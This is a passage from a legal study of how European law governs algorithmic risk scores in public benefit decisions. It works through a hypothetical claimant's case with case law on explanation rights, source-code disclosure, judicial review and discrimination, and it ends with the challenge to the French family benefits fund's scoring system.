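Whether the reasons were independent depends largely on when the official formed them. Brandes argues in *Record Sufficiency* (2026) that a decision record must be true, and that a reader with only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the outcome, know its limits, work through the decision again and challenge it. The authority should make the record when it decides, because a reader cannot tell a record made later from a rationalisation.

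The most informative arrangement for Ms A would be for the official to reach a provisional conclusion before seeing the score. The office could mix some randomly chosen files into the queue, so that the official could not tell that a file had been flagged just from receiving it. The system would lock each entry before showing the next item.

| Stage | What the system stores | What a reviewer can test |
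|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Input data, model version, score and cut-off | Whether the score used correct data |
| Examination, with the score hidden | Documents opened, earnings found, rule applied, provisional conclusion | Whether the official had grounds before seeing the score |
| Score revealed | Any change to the conclusion, and why | Whether the score changed the official's mind |
| Drafting with a language model | Model version, full prompt, past cases supplied, first draft | Whether the proposed outcome changes when the score or past outcomes change |
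| Decision | Final letter, the official's edits, time of signature | Whether the letter gives the grounds recorded earlier |

Suppose that, before seeing the score, the official writes "payroll €1,700 a month, declared €700, no benefit due under section 12". If the letter later gives the same ground, the score cannot have prompted it. If the official first writes "no discrepancy found" and records an overpayment only after seeing the score, they may have looked again and found a real mistake, or may have read too much into the evidence, but the reviewer would at least know which document to examine.

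Standard forms do not guarantee such detail, because a form can have a box for the facts and a box for the statute and still leave out why the statute applies to the facts. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. This is the omission that would hurt Ms A most. The figure is only indicative, because the sample was small and a language model coded it, though Brandes checked the results.

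Software can check that every box is filled in, but in Brandes's tests a false record passed every automatic check. An official could open the payroll records, ignore them and write down whatever justified a suspension. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the record, such as the payroll database's access log. The office could also give the same documents to another official who has not seen the score or the first conclusion. If that official finds no overpayment, the office should reopen the case. If the second official agrees with the first, that would confirm that the documents support the decision, but not prove that the first official relied on them.

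## What can a person learn about the system, and what may stay secret?

A good record helps Ms A only if she can obtain it, and she may not know that a model was involved. European law gives her several ways to find out, which provide different kinds of information.

| Route | What it yields | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The fact that an authority uses a system, and its purpose | The person affected |
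| Public register | The supplier, the purpose and summaries of impact assessments | Anyone |
| GDPR access request | The person's data and, for fully automated decisions, how the system used them | The person affected |
| Case file | The documents behind the individual decision | The parties to the case |
| Freedom of information | General documents such as specifications, test results and sometimes source code | Usually anyone |

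### Notices and registers

From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under recital 93, the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation under Article 86. The Act does not specify when deployers must give the notice. A leaflet sent with Ms A's first payment might satisfy the wording, but it would not tell her that a score led to the letter she has just received. The French notice is more useful in this respect because it must appear in the decision itself.

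The GDPR already requires authorities to tell people about fully automated decisions unprompted. But an office that believes its official really makes the decision will conclude that this duty does not apply, and Ms A will have no reason to suspect otherwise.

The AI Act also creates a public EU database. Providers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Public authorities must register their use of these systems and include summaries of their fundamental-rights and data protection impact assessments. An authority may not use a system that should be registered but isn't. Like Article 86, these duties depend on the high-risk classification, so they will have little practical effect before December 2027.

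A journalist could use the database to find every benefits office that has bought the same model. Travellers and suspects will learn much less, because systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. Some countries have their own registers, and the Netherlands has had one since December 2022. But these registers all describe systems in general terms, largely in the authorities' own words, and Ms A could not learn from any of them why her score was 75.

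### What counts as an explanation: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Ms A can ask the office for her personal data, including the score, and for any available information on where the data came from. If the decision was fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

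A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court found that the company had still not explained it adequately. CK tried to enforce that ruling, but the city of Vienna's enforcement authority considered that the company had already done enough. The court hearing CK's appeal asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell CK.

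The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. The controller must explain the processing even when it is complex.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision. They cannot do that if they are unable to read the formula or find the important step among several hundred. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

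Such an explanation could list Ms A's three factors and their points, give the cut-off of 70, and state that she would have scored 60 if she had lived with a partner. She could then check the dates of her moves and challenge the use of her household type. But the explanation could not replace a statement of reasons.

### When the right arises: the German SCHUFA judgments

*Dun & Bradstreet* concerned a customer who had already lost a contract. On 21 October 2026, in a case against SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on whether people can demand the same information before anything has happened to them.

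Four claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the company had already sent them tables of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with the estimated probability that each person would meet their commitments, and the types of data used with the associated risk of default. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had largely agreed with the claimants that they should also see the method behind these figures.

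The Federal Court of Justice partly set aside the Dresden judgments, and the Dresden court must hear all four cases again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) summarises the test as whether a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. The lawyer Beata Hubrig explains that people therefore have no right to the deeper information until they have suffered a concrete disadvantage, such as a refused loan (*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026).

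If a bank refuses a customer shortly after SCHUFA sends it a score, the court will also presume that the score caused the refusal, so the customer no longer has to find out what happened inside the bank.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that the judgments reduce a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. This objection matters in practice, because people who may see a flawed calculation only after losing the flat cannot correct it in time. But the text of the GDPR gives the German court some support. Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions covered by Article 22, and under the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling, a score becomes such a decision when someone draws strongly on it. The court could have read the words "at least in those cases" more broadly, but they do not clearly require a broader reading.

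A few weeks before the judgments, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, criticised German civil courts for finding new arguments to preserve their old case law on credit scoring. However, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, ordered disclosure in April 2025. The headnote of its judgment requires an intelligible account of which data affected the score, how, and with what weight. That may still be a reasonable guide to what the explanation should contain once the right arises, although it comes from a court of first instance and predates the October judgments. A new provision on scoring in the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, will also affect later disputes.

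If a court applied the German presumption to Ms A's case, a suspension two days after her score would suggest that the score had caused it. The office would then need to show from its logs that an official had decided on other grounds. But the presumption comes from disputes about private contracts, and German social courts investigate the facts themselves, so they may need it less.

### The case file

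A party to administrative proceedings can often learn more from the file than from a data request, because the file contains documents and not just personal data. Article 41 of the Charter gives people access to their file at EU bodies, subject to legitimate confidentiality and to professional and business secrecy. National authorities that apply EU law must give similar access under the rights of the defence. In *Ispas* (2017), a Romanian tax case, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to obtain, on request, the information and documents the authority considered in making its decision. The authority may restrict access only if a public-interest objective justifies it.

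Ms A's file should contain the payroll records, the note of her telephone call and the score, if the official saw it. The law is less clear about the log showing that the official opened only the score page. An office may treat the log as technical data about its staff, but Ms A can reply that it is the best evidence of what the official considered.

Her file will probably not include the model's error rates or the tests the office ran before buying it, because no official consulted those documents in her case and they concern all 10,000 recipients. To obtain them, she would normally need a freedom of information request, which a journalist or an association can make for her.

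### Freedom of information: the BOSCO case

A Spanish court has issued one of Europe's most detailed judgments on access to the code of a public decision-making system. The case concerned the *bono social*, which cuts electricity bills by 35 per cent for vulnerable consumers and 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones. Eligibility usually depends on income and household size, with higher income limits in circumstances such as disability or gender violence. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

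People apply to their electricity supplier, which enters their details in BOSCO, a program run by the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO checks the details against official databases and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. The supplier has to follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason only when the check cannot be carried out. Otherwise, the applicant has no way to find out the reason for the result. Spain's data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR.

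Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, found that BOSCO was refusing the discount to widows who were entitled to it. It also found that the program asked large families for a form of consent the rules did not require. Civio wanted the source code to look for further errors.

#### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the Council considered protected by intellectual property rights. The ministry then handed over a functional analysis of the program and a set of test cases showing how it should treat different kinds of applicant.

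In 2021 a court of first instance upheld the refusal to release the code, and in 2024 the Audiencia Nacional, a higher court with national jurisdiction, did the same. The lower courts reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that an applicant who disagreed with the result could prove that they met the statutory conditions, whatever the program had done.

That argument is serious, because a widow can show her pension certificate without reading the code, just as Ms A can show her payslips. But it holds only if the widow knows that something has gone wrong. If she learns from BOSCO only that she does not meet the requirements, she may believe it, and so may every other widow affected by the same error.

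#### Intellectual property

The Spanish Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The judges accepted that copyright protected the code, as Civio had conceded at the hearing. But Spain's transparency law allows such a limit on access only if it is justified and proportionate in the particular case.

Copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The court found this purpose much weaker where the administration had written a program itself, as electricity legislation required, to serve the public. The administration could also reduce the risk of misuse by attaching conditions to disclosure, such as a ban on passing on the code or a duty of confidentiality. The court weighed this limited risk against the public interest in checking that a program deciding on help for poor households followed the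 law.

#### Security

The state also argued that attackers could study the code, find unknown weaknesses and access databases containing sensitive information about applicants. The National Cryptologic Centre had reported that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that there was a risk. But the report's statement was true of any application, so treating it as decisive would have prevented all access to public source code. The lower courts had never weighed the risk against the interest in disclosure.

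The judges added that the code contained no applicants' personal data, that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Disclosure may still be unsafe in some cases, but under this reasoning an authority that refuses it must identify a specific danger in the system at issue and explain why confidentiality conditions would not deal with it.

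#### What Civio has received

The court ordered the administration to give Civio the complete code, because a functional description was not enough to check exactly how the program worked. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes the case files public, including the functional analysis and the test cases from 2019, but the files it lists do not include the source code. The judgment gives Civio access to the code but does not order its publication, so Civio could receive it on terms that prevent sharing.

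Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* is broadly right that the judgment requires transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights, but the duty to release source code is narrower. The court held that transparency "may" require releasing the code, and relied on features of BOSCO such as its automatic results, its failure to give reasons and its role in granting social rights.

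The judgment would also help Ms A less than it helps Spanish widows, because BOSCO translates fixed legal rules into code that a reader can compare with the statute. The code of a learned model may contain little more than an instruction to multiply each input by its weight and add the results. Under the court's reasoning, a request should cover whatever is necessary to check the system, which for a learned model is seldom the code alone. To judge Ms A's model, an expert would need the weights, the training data and the error rates.

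The judgment rests on Spanish law, which lets anyone request public information without giving reasons. Elsewhere, the European Convention may provide a more limited right. The Spanish judges cited *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v Hungary* (2016), in which the European Court of Human Rights recognised a right of access to information under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. That right depends on the purpose of the request, the public interest in the information, the requester's role as a watchdog and whether the information is already available. A foundation like Civio can meet these conditions more easily than Ms A, who mainly wants her benefit back.

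### French university admissions

France's Constitutional Council had to balance access against another kind of secrecy, that of academic deliberations. Applicants to French universities use a national platform, Parcoursup. Where a course has too many applicants, academic staff rank them, and some universities use their own algorithms to help. The law exempted these algorithms from the usual transparency rules to protect the staff's deliberations. Rejected applicants could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision in their own case, but other people, including the student union UNEF, could not.

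In decision 2020-834 QPC of April 2020, the Council derived a constitutional right of access to administrative documents from the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. It accepted that the secrecy of deliberations could justify limits on this right, but held that withholding the criteria from outsiders once the admissions process was over would be disproportionate. Each institution therefore had to publish the criteria it had used and state how far it had used an algorithm to apply them.

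The Council did not require universities to publish their algorithms or the exact weight of each criterion. UNEF could therefore learn that a course took account of an applicant's school, for example, but perhaps not how many places had depended on it. The decision is still useful because it shows that an authority's good reason for keeping criteria confidential while using them may no longer apply a few months later.

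### Trade secrets

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying their models. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

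This procedure prevents the company from judging its own claim. The person may still not see everything, and the outcome should depend on what the information would reveal. The training method and the full code could be valuable to a competitor, but the fact that a single-parent household added 15 points to Ms A's score seems much less valuable, and she needs it to make her case.

Ms A's explanation would reveal the baseline and three of the model's weights. Suppliers can correctly object that a competitor who collected such explanations from enough people could reconstruct a simple points model completely. But a model that anyone can rebuild from a few dozen letters was never a well-protected secret. A public authority can also deal with the problem when it buys the system, by making the right to explain the system's results a condition of the contract. If it signs without that right, the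 affected person should not bear the consequences.

### Gaming of fraud checks

Authorities often argue that people who know the risk indicators will change their behaviour to avoid them. This was the Dutch state's reason for keeping the SyRI model secret. The GDPR lets states restrict the right of access to protect important public interests, including social security, but only through legislation that respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate.

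The strength of the argument depends on the indicator. If people learn that declaring income late adds 22 points, more of them will declare on time, which is what the office wants. Few people would turn down a better flat to avoid the 18 points for moving, though someone hiding income might delay reporting a move. The danger is greater when dishonest people can easily change an indicator that honest people have no reason to change, such as a particular phrase in an application form.

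The exact cut-off and weights are also more useful to a fraudster than a general list of factors, because someone who knows them can calculate how to keep their score at 69, just below the cut-off. The office could respond by checking some people at random, but this alone is a weak deterrent. If it made 50 random checks a year among the 9,500 people below the cut-off, each person would have a 1 in 190 chance of being checked. Comparing everyone's declarations with payroll records would be harder to evade, because recipients cannot change what their employer reports.

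Authorities can also disclose different things to different people. They could publish the types of data and the error rates, tell each person which factors applied to them after the check is over, and show the complete model only to a court or an independent auditor. The Court of Justice accepted a version of this for passenger screening in *Ligue des droits humains*. The French family benefits fund has published its current code, which makes it harder for other authorities to claim that a scoring system cannot operate once people know how it works.

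### National security: from *ZZ* to *Bukla*

Secrecy is easiest to justify where disclosure could expose an informant or an investigation, but even then the Court of Justice requires some disclosure. In *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013), the United Kingdom had refused entry to a French-Algerian dual national on grounds of public security, relying largely on evidence that he was not allowed to see. The Court held that the state must prove that full disclosure would harm its security. Even if the state proves this, it must tell the person the "essence of the grounds". The Court allowed more secrecy for the evidence than for the grounds, because evidence can reveal sources and methods.

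Hungary has tested this rule repeatedly. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes how security agencies issue opinions that a foreign national is a threat, which the immigration authority must follow. Because the information is classified, neither the person nor the immigration authority learns the reasons. Hungary argued that people had enough protection because judges could read the classified file. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which litigates these cases, so she gives one side's account, but the judgments largely support it.

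In *GM* (2022), an asylum case, the Court of Justice held that the asylum authority cannot be bound by a security opinion that gives no reasons. It also held that a judge's access to the file does not make up for the person's inability to answer the allegations. Only that person can explain, for example, that they were in another city on the day of a meeting. In *NW and PQ* (2024), which concerned residence permits for certain relatives of EU citizens, the Court applied the duty to disclose the essence of the grounds.

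The effects in Hungary were mixed. In several cases after *GM*, according to Matevžič, the agencies withdrew their finding that someone was a threat instead of disclosing the grounds for it. This suggests that secrecy had allowed some findings to stand that the agencies were unwilling to defend. It does not prove that the findings were baseless, since an agency might give up a sound case to protect a source. In other cases, people received a single sentence citing an offence in the criminal code, which gave them too little information to respond to.

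Hungary's supreme court responded in 2025 by requiring judges to ask a public prosecutor to inspect the classified material and say whether the person was a threat, but the person still learned nothing. Hungarian authorities also kept arguing that the earlier judgments did not apply to other kinds of immigration case. According to Matevžič, the latest ruling in the line, *Bukla* (C-26/25), reinforces both the right to know and the primacy of EU law over conflicting national rules.

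None of these cases concerned an algorithm, so applying them to an opaque score is an analogy. The analogy fits best where an official must follow a score without knowing the reasons for it. That official is in much the same position as the Hungarian immigration authority, and the person affected has just as little to respond to. If an unexplained opinion from a security agency cannot bind the deciding authority, an unexplained score probably should not either, especially in a benefits case, where no informant is at risk.

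The analogy is weaker in two respects. First, the Court was interpreting particular EU rules on asylum and residence together with the Charter, and these may not cover the suspension of a purely national benefit. Second, the agencies know their reasons and choose to withhold them, so a court can order them to disclose more. If a benefits office uses a neural network that nobody can explain, Ms A may not learn why her score was high even if a court orders the office to hand over every document it has.

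## How does a court review a decision shaped by an algorithm?

Even if the benefits office hands over every document, Ms A still needs a judge with the power to examine them and the means to understand them. European courts will usually decide for themselves a factual question such as how much she earned in March, but they often hesitate to replace an authority's technical judgement or forecast with their own.

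### What Article 47 requires

Article 47 of the Charter gives anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial court. The court must hold a fair and public hearing and decide within a reasonable time. People who cannot afford a lawyer have a right to legal aid if they need it for effective access to justice. Article 47 covers Ms A's claims about the scoring. If her benefit is purely national, though, the dispute over the suspension may fall only under Article 6 of the Convention and its test of full jurisdiction.

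The Court of Justice applies a similar test under Article 47. In *Otis* (2012), the Commission had fined several lift manufacturers for running a cartel and then sued them in a Belgian court for the EU's own losses. The Belgian court had to accept the Commission's finding that the cartel existed, and the manufacturers argued that this denied them a fair hearing. The Court of Justice agreed that a tribunal must be able to consider every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute. But it found no violation, because the manufacturers could challenge the Commission's finding in the EU courts. A court may therefore have to accept another body's finding, but only if the person affected can have a different court review it.

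### Full review and limited review

A court can decide whether the office overpaid Ms A by comparing her declarations with payroll records. This is an ordinary question of fact, and it doesn't become a technical question because the office used a complicated tool to answer it.

Other questions are themselves technical. In *Upjohn* (1999), the British authorities had withdrawn their authorisation for a sleeping drug. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require national courts to replace the authorities' assessment of complex medical evidence with their own. Courts needed only to check for manifest errors, misuse of powers and clear excesses of discretion.

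Later judgments made this limited review more demanding. *Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned the Commission's forecast of how a merger in the packaging industry would affect competition. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. They must also check that the authority followed proper procedure, including the duties to examine the case carefully and give reasons that the Court described in *Technische Universität München*.

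In *Fahimian* (2017), the Court took a similar approach to a forecast about one person. Germany had refused a student visa to an Iranian woman who wanted to do a doctorate in IT security, because it feared she might later pass on what she had learned. The Court gave the authorities wide discretion in assessing that risk, but required national courts to verify that the refusal had a sufficiently solid factual basis.

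Suppose an employment service refuses a jobseeker a training place because a model predicts that she would not find work afterwards. Under the limited standard, a court could review the refusal without making its own prediction. It could ask whether the service had entered her qualifications correctly, whether the model had left out a recent qualification, and how often similar predictions had come true. If most of those predictions had been wrong, this one could hardly support the refusal.

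Authorities can reasonably reply that judges are not statisticians and may wrongly find fault with models they do not understand. But courts defer to an authority because it has expertise and has used it. If nobody at the employment service has tested the supplier's model, the court has no expert judgement to defer to. The service could earn some deference by testing the model on its own past cases and showing the court the results.

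### Four possible targets

A claimant can attack an algorithmic decision at four points, and each calls for different evidence.

| Target | Question in Ms A's case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Did she declare late and move twice? | Declarations, address records |
| Model | How well does the score identify overpaid people, and does it work equally well for different groups? | Weights, training data, error rates |
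| Official's assessment | Did the facts justify a suspension? | Case file, payroll records, logs |
| Decision to use the system | May the office score all its recipients at all? | Legislation, impact assessments, results of other methods |

Errors in the data are the easiest to prove. If the office had mixed up two people's addresses and Ms A had never moved, her score would have been 57 and she would not have been on the list. A court can establish this without knowing anything about machine learning.

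Challenging the model helps Ms A only if the score influenced the decision. If the official found an overpayment in the payroll records, the office will argue that she owes the money however badly the model works. She could reply that the office would never have opened her file without an unlawful score. *WebMindLicenses* (2015), a VAT case, gives her some support. The Court of Justice held there that national courts must disregard evidence that a tax authority obtained or used in breach of the Charter. But that case concerned intercepted communications and seized emails. The office could have obtained Ms A's payroll records lawfully without any score, so a court might well admit them.

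The decision to use a system affects everyone subject to it, and a court may be able to rule on that decision without examining the model. In *Municipality of Nice* (2026), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, concluded that current law did not permit the algorithmic processing at issue. If the law allows a system in principle, the court must still decide whether its use is proportionate, as the Dutch court did with SyRI.

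### AERIUS: the duty to open up the calculation

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, dealt with the second target in a judgment of 17 May 2017. An environmental group had challenged permits for livestock farms in North Brabant. Nitrogen from manure can damage protected nature reserves, and a national programme allowed new emissions only within limits. The authorities used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each farm would deposit on the reserves.

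The Council of State saw a risk that such a program would become a "black box" to anyone who wanted to object. Only the authorities would know what had gone into the calculation, which would put their opponents at a disadvantage in court. The ministers responsible for the programme therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS fully, in good time, on their own initiative and in an accessible form. This was meant to let opponents check these elements, or have an expert check them, and contest them with reasons, so that a court could review the permits properly.

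The choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation can each change the result. One choice is how small a deposit must be for the program to exclude it. The data include the number of animals on a farm, and an assumption might be that emissions elsewhere will fall in the coming years. An opponent who received only the final figure could not dispute any of them.

In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to computer models that municipalities use to value homes for tax. In 2019, after a ruling from the Court of Justice on EU nature protection law, the Council of State held that the nitrogen programme could not serve as a basis for permits. The programme relied on the expected benefits of future measures that were not certain enough, a defect unrelated to the software.

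The duty would help Ms A because the office would have to explain the model without waiting for her to ask the right question. It is harder to apply in full to a learned model, because the model was trained on other recipients' case files, which the office cannot simply publish. The office could publish a description of those files, how it defined an overpayment, why it chose 70 as the cut-off and how often the flags were wrong. It could then give the files themselves only to an expert appointed by the court.

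### How courts handle technical evidence

*Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It is the concluding chapter of a study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* and draws on national reports and hypothetical cases from several European countries, the United States and China. None of these countries exempts automated decisions from judicial review. A claimant can also challenge the algorithm along with the decision, much as administrative lawyers have long challenged a general rule together with an individual measure based on it.

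The grounds of review differ from country to country.

| Country | Route or ground that the study describes |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Judicial review for unreasonableness or unfairness, or because the authority has tied its own hands with a rigid rule |
| Spain and Italy | Ordinary administrative appeals and court actions, which can include faults specific to automation |
| Netherlands | Objections and appeals, for example because the criteria and parameters are not transparent |
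| Estonia | Appeal to an administrative court, with the authority responsible for what its system decides |
| Austria | A request to halt the automated process and have a person assess the case, even before the decision |

Ms A could find the British ground of review about rigid rules useful. If the statute says that the office "may" suspend a benefit, parliament expects it to consider each case. If the office were instructed to suspend everyone who scores 70 or more, it would be applying the score instead of considering each case, however good the model was.

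Ferrari Zumbini reports that courts in some countries review technical scores by the same standard as an expert official's judgement. They check whether the reasoning is logical, consistent and not arbitrary. The authority must therefore show how the model weighted the various factors, because otherwise the court cannot tell whether the model gave one factor too much weight and neglected another.

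Few judges can read code, so courts appoint technical assistants to analyse it. Estonian judges reportedly have considerable technical expertise because they are used to digital government. The study also suggests specialised court divisions, and perhaps an ombudsman who could resolve errors before they reach a court.

The chapter's method is better suited to comparing legal rules than to finding out what judges do. It states that in France, a decision without the compulsory notice about algorithms is void. Yet Ducros and colleagues found that this argument succeeded in only one of the 163 French judgments they examined. Other countries may have a similar gap between the standard of review on paper and what judges do in practice, such as whether they ever ask for a model's error rates.

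A court-appointed expert can also unintentionally take over the judge's role. In *Mantovanelli v France* (1997), a French administrative court had relied on a medical expert's report about a young woman's death in hospital. Her parents could not attend the expert's interviews or see the documents the expert used. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because the subject was outside the judges' knowledge, the report was likely to have a decisive influence, and the parents had no effective chance to comment on the evidence before the expert wrote the report. Ms A should therefore be able to question an expert's method while the work is under way, not just respond to the conclusions.

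An expert who is asked whether the model is accurate may answer that it flags only 4 per cent of people with correct payments. It is more useful to the judge to ask what proportion of the people who scored between 70 and 80 had been overpaid. The court should not leave a statistician to decide whether that proportion is high enough to justify stopping someone's income, because that is a legal question.

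Such a report could easily cost more than a few months of income support, so few people in Ms A's position would ask for one, and few courts would order one on their own initiative. Thorough reviews of public models are therefore more likely in cases that associations bring on behalf of many people.

### Who has to prove discrimination?

Ms A suspects that the 15 points for single parents cause the office to flag too many women. A claimant normally has to prove such an allegation, but Ms A has no figures on the other people on the list. Under EU equality directives, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none.

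Opacity can make it easier for a claimant to shift the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements under a system so obscure that staff could not tell why one person earned more than another. Men earned about 7 per cent more than women on average. The Court of Justice held that if women could show such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate.

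Danfoss's employees had average pay figures as evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer could show only that a German company had rejected her twice without interviewing her or telling her why. The Court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file. But a national court could treat the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts that raised a presumption of discrimination.

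Suppose the office in Ms A's case has 6,000 female and 4,000 male recipients, and its list of 500 contains 400 women and 100 men. The model would then have flagged 6.7 per cent of the women and 2.5 per cent of the men. That difference should be enough for a presumption. The office might answer that it simply overpays women more often. Suppose the 100 correct flags consist of 50 women and 50 men:

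| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged wrongly | 350 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12.5% | 50% |

The office's answer would fail, because a flag on a man is four times as likely to be correct as a flag on a woman. A court can work this out with simple arithmetic if it can make the office produce the four numbers in the middle of the table.

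The directives do not cover every benefit. The Race Equality Directive covers social protection in general, so it would apply if Ms A complained of ethnic discrimination. Directive 79/7, on equal treatment of men and women in social security, is narrower. In *Jackson and Cresswell* (1992), the Court of Justice held that it did not extend to a general benefit for people whose income is too low to live on. Ms A would probably have to base a sex discrimination claim on national law and Article 14 of the Convention. Under Article 14, the burden of proof can also shift to an authority that holds the relevant facts.

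A duty to investigate in advance can help claimants more than a rule about the burden of proof. In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal reviewed South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. British equality law requires public bodies to consider the discriminatory effects of their actions. The police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and for commercial reasons the manufacturer would not disclose the training data. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it ruled against the police on this point because they had not tried to find out.

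Data protection law also puts much of the burden of proof on the authority. In *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a Latvian tax authority had to show that it had tried to collect as little personal data as possible. By the same reasoning, Ms A's office would have to justify each piece of data it feeds into the model.

### The French family benefits fund

The largest case of this kind in Europe is probably the one before the Conseil d'État against the French family benefits fund, CNAF. According to La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the challenge, the fund's algorithm analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month. A person's score rises if they have a low income, are unemployed, or receive the minimum income benefit or a disability benefit.

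The claimants first had to find a decision to challenge, because the fund had never published its decision to introduce the system. The English version of their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published, describes a decision "revealed in various documents and communications". They asked the fund's director to revoke it. The director did not answer, and under French law that silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. In October, 15 organisations challenged the refusal. Ten more have since joined them, including trade unions and digital rights groups from other countries.

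The fund answered in a brief dated 20 January 2026. Its arguments are known mainly from the claimants' reply, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, which quotes them to refute them.

#### Is the score a decision?

The claimants rely on *SCHUFA* and say that the score itself is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The fund replies that only an administrative act can be a decision, that opening a check does not affect people significantly, and that its inspectors do not see the scores.

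The first of these replies is weak, since the Court of Justice defined "decision" in *SCHUFA* independently of national administrative law. The last is not much stronger, because even if inspectors do not see the scores, their software lists the files in order of score. According to minutes of the fund's AI ethics committee quoted in the claimants' brief, inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1 per cent. Minutes from CNAF (2025) show that the committee was also warned that courts might treat the process as automated, despite the inspectors' involvement, if they found the score decisive.

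The fund has a stronger argument when it says that a check is not a significant effect. A check is not a refusal, and most people could tolerate a request for a payslip. But CNAF (2026) itself describes its checks as comprehensive. They usually cover more than one benefit, and inspectors verify everything they can in a file. The more a check disrupts someone's life or delays their money, the more its effect resembles that of the refused loan in *SCHUFA*.

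#### Is it discriminatory?

The claimants' main evidence of indirect discrimination is a study by the fund's statistics department. It compares the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores to all recipients in 2024. According to the claimants' brief, the high-scoring group contains a disproportionate number of people who receive the minimum income benefit, housing benefit, support for children who lack a parent's maintenance, or an allowance for a disabled child. The claimants have the study partly because the fund sent it to the ethics committee, on which some of them sit, and Ms A would have no such source.

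The fund says the study is neither reliable nor significant for this purpose. One weakness is that a high score does not always lead to a check. In 2021, the fund's 254,158 score-driven checks covered about 1.9 per cent of its 13.66 million households. The claimants reply that the checked households are almost all within the top 5 per cent, so the imbalance is very unlikely to disappear among them. This is plausible, but a direct comparison would be better, and only the fund can provide it. If the court accepts the study as enough for a presumption, it will be up to the fund to produce figures on the people it actually checked.

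The fund also concedes that its method inevitably selects poorer households more often than better-off ones, though it selects households with no income at all less often. It adds that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would also affect groups differently. The claimants treat the concession as an admission of discrimination, because French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability. The fund could still try to justify the difference. Benefits that depend on monthly income need frequent recalculation and probably produce more errors, so even an unbiased search would find more errors among poorer people. As in Ms A's case, the court would need to know how often the flags were correct in each group to assess that defence.

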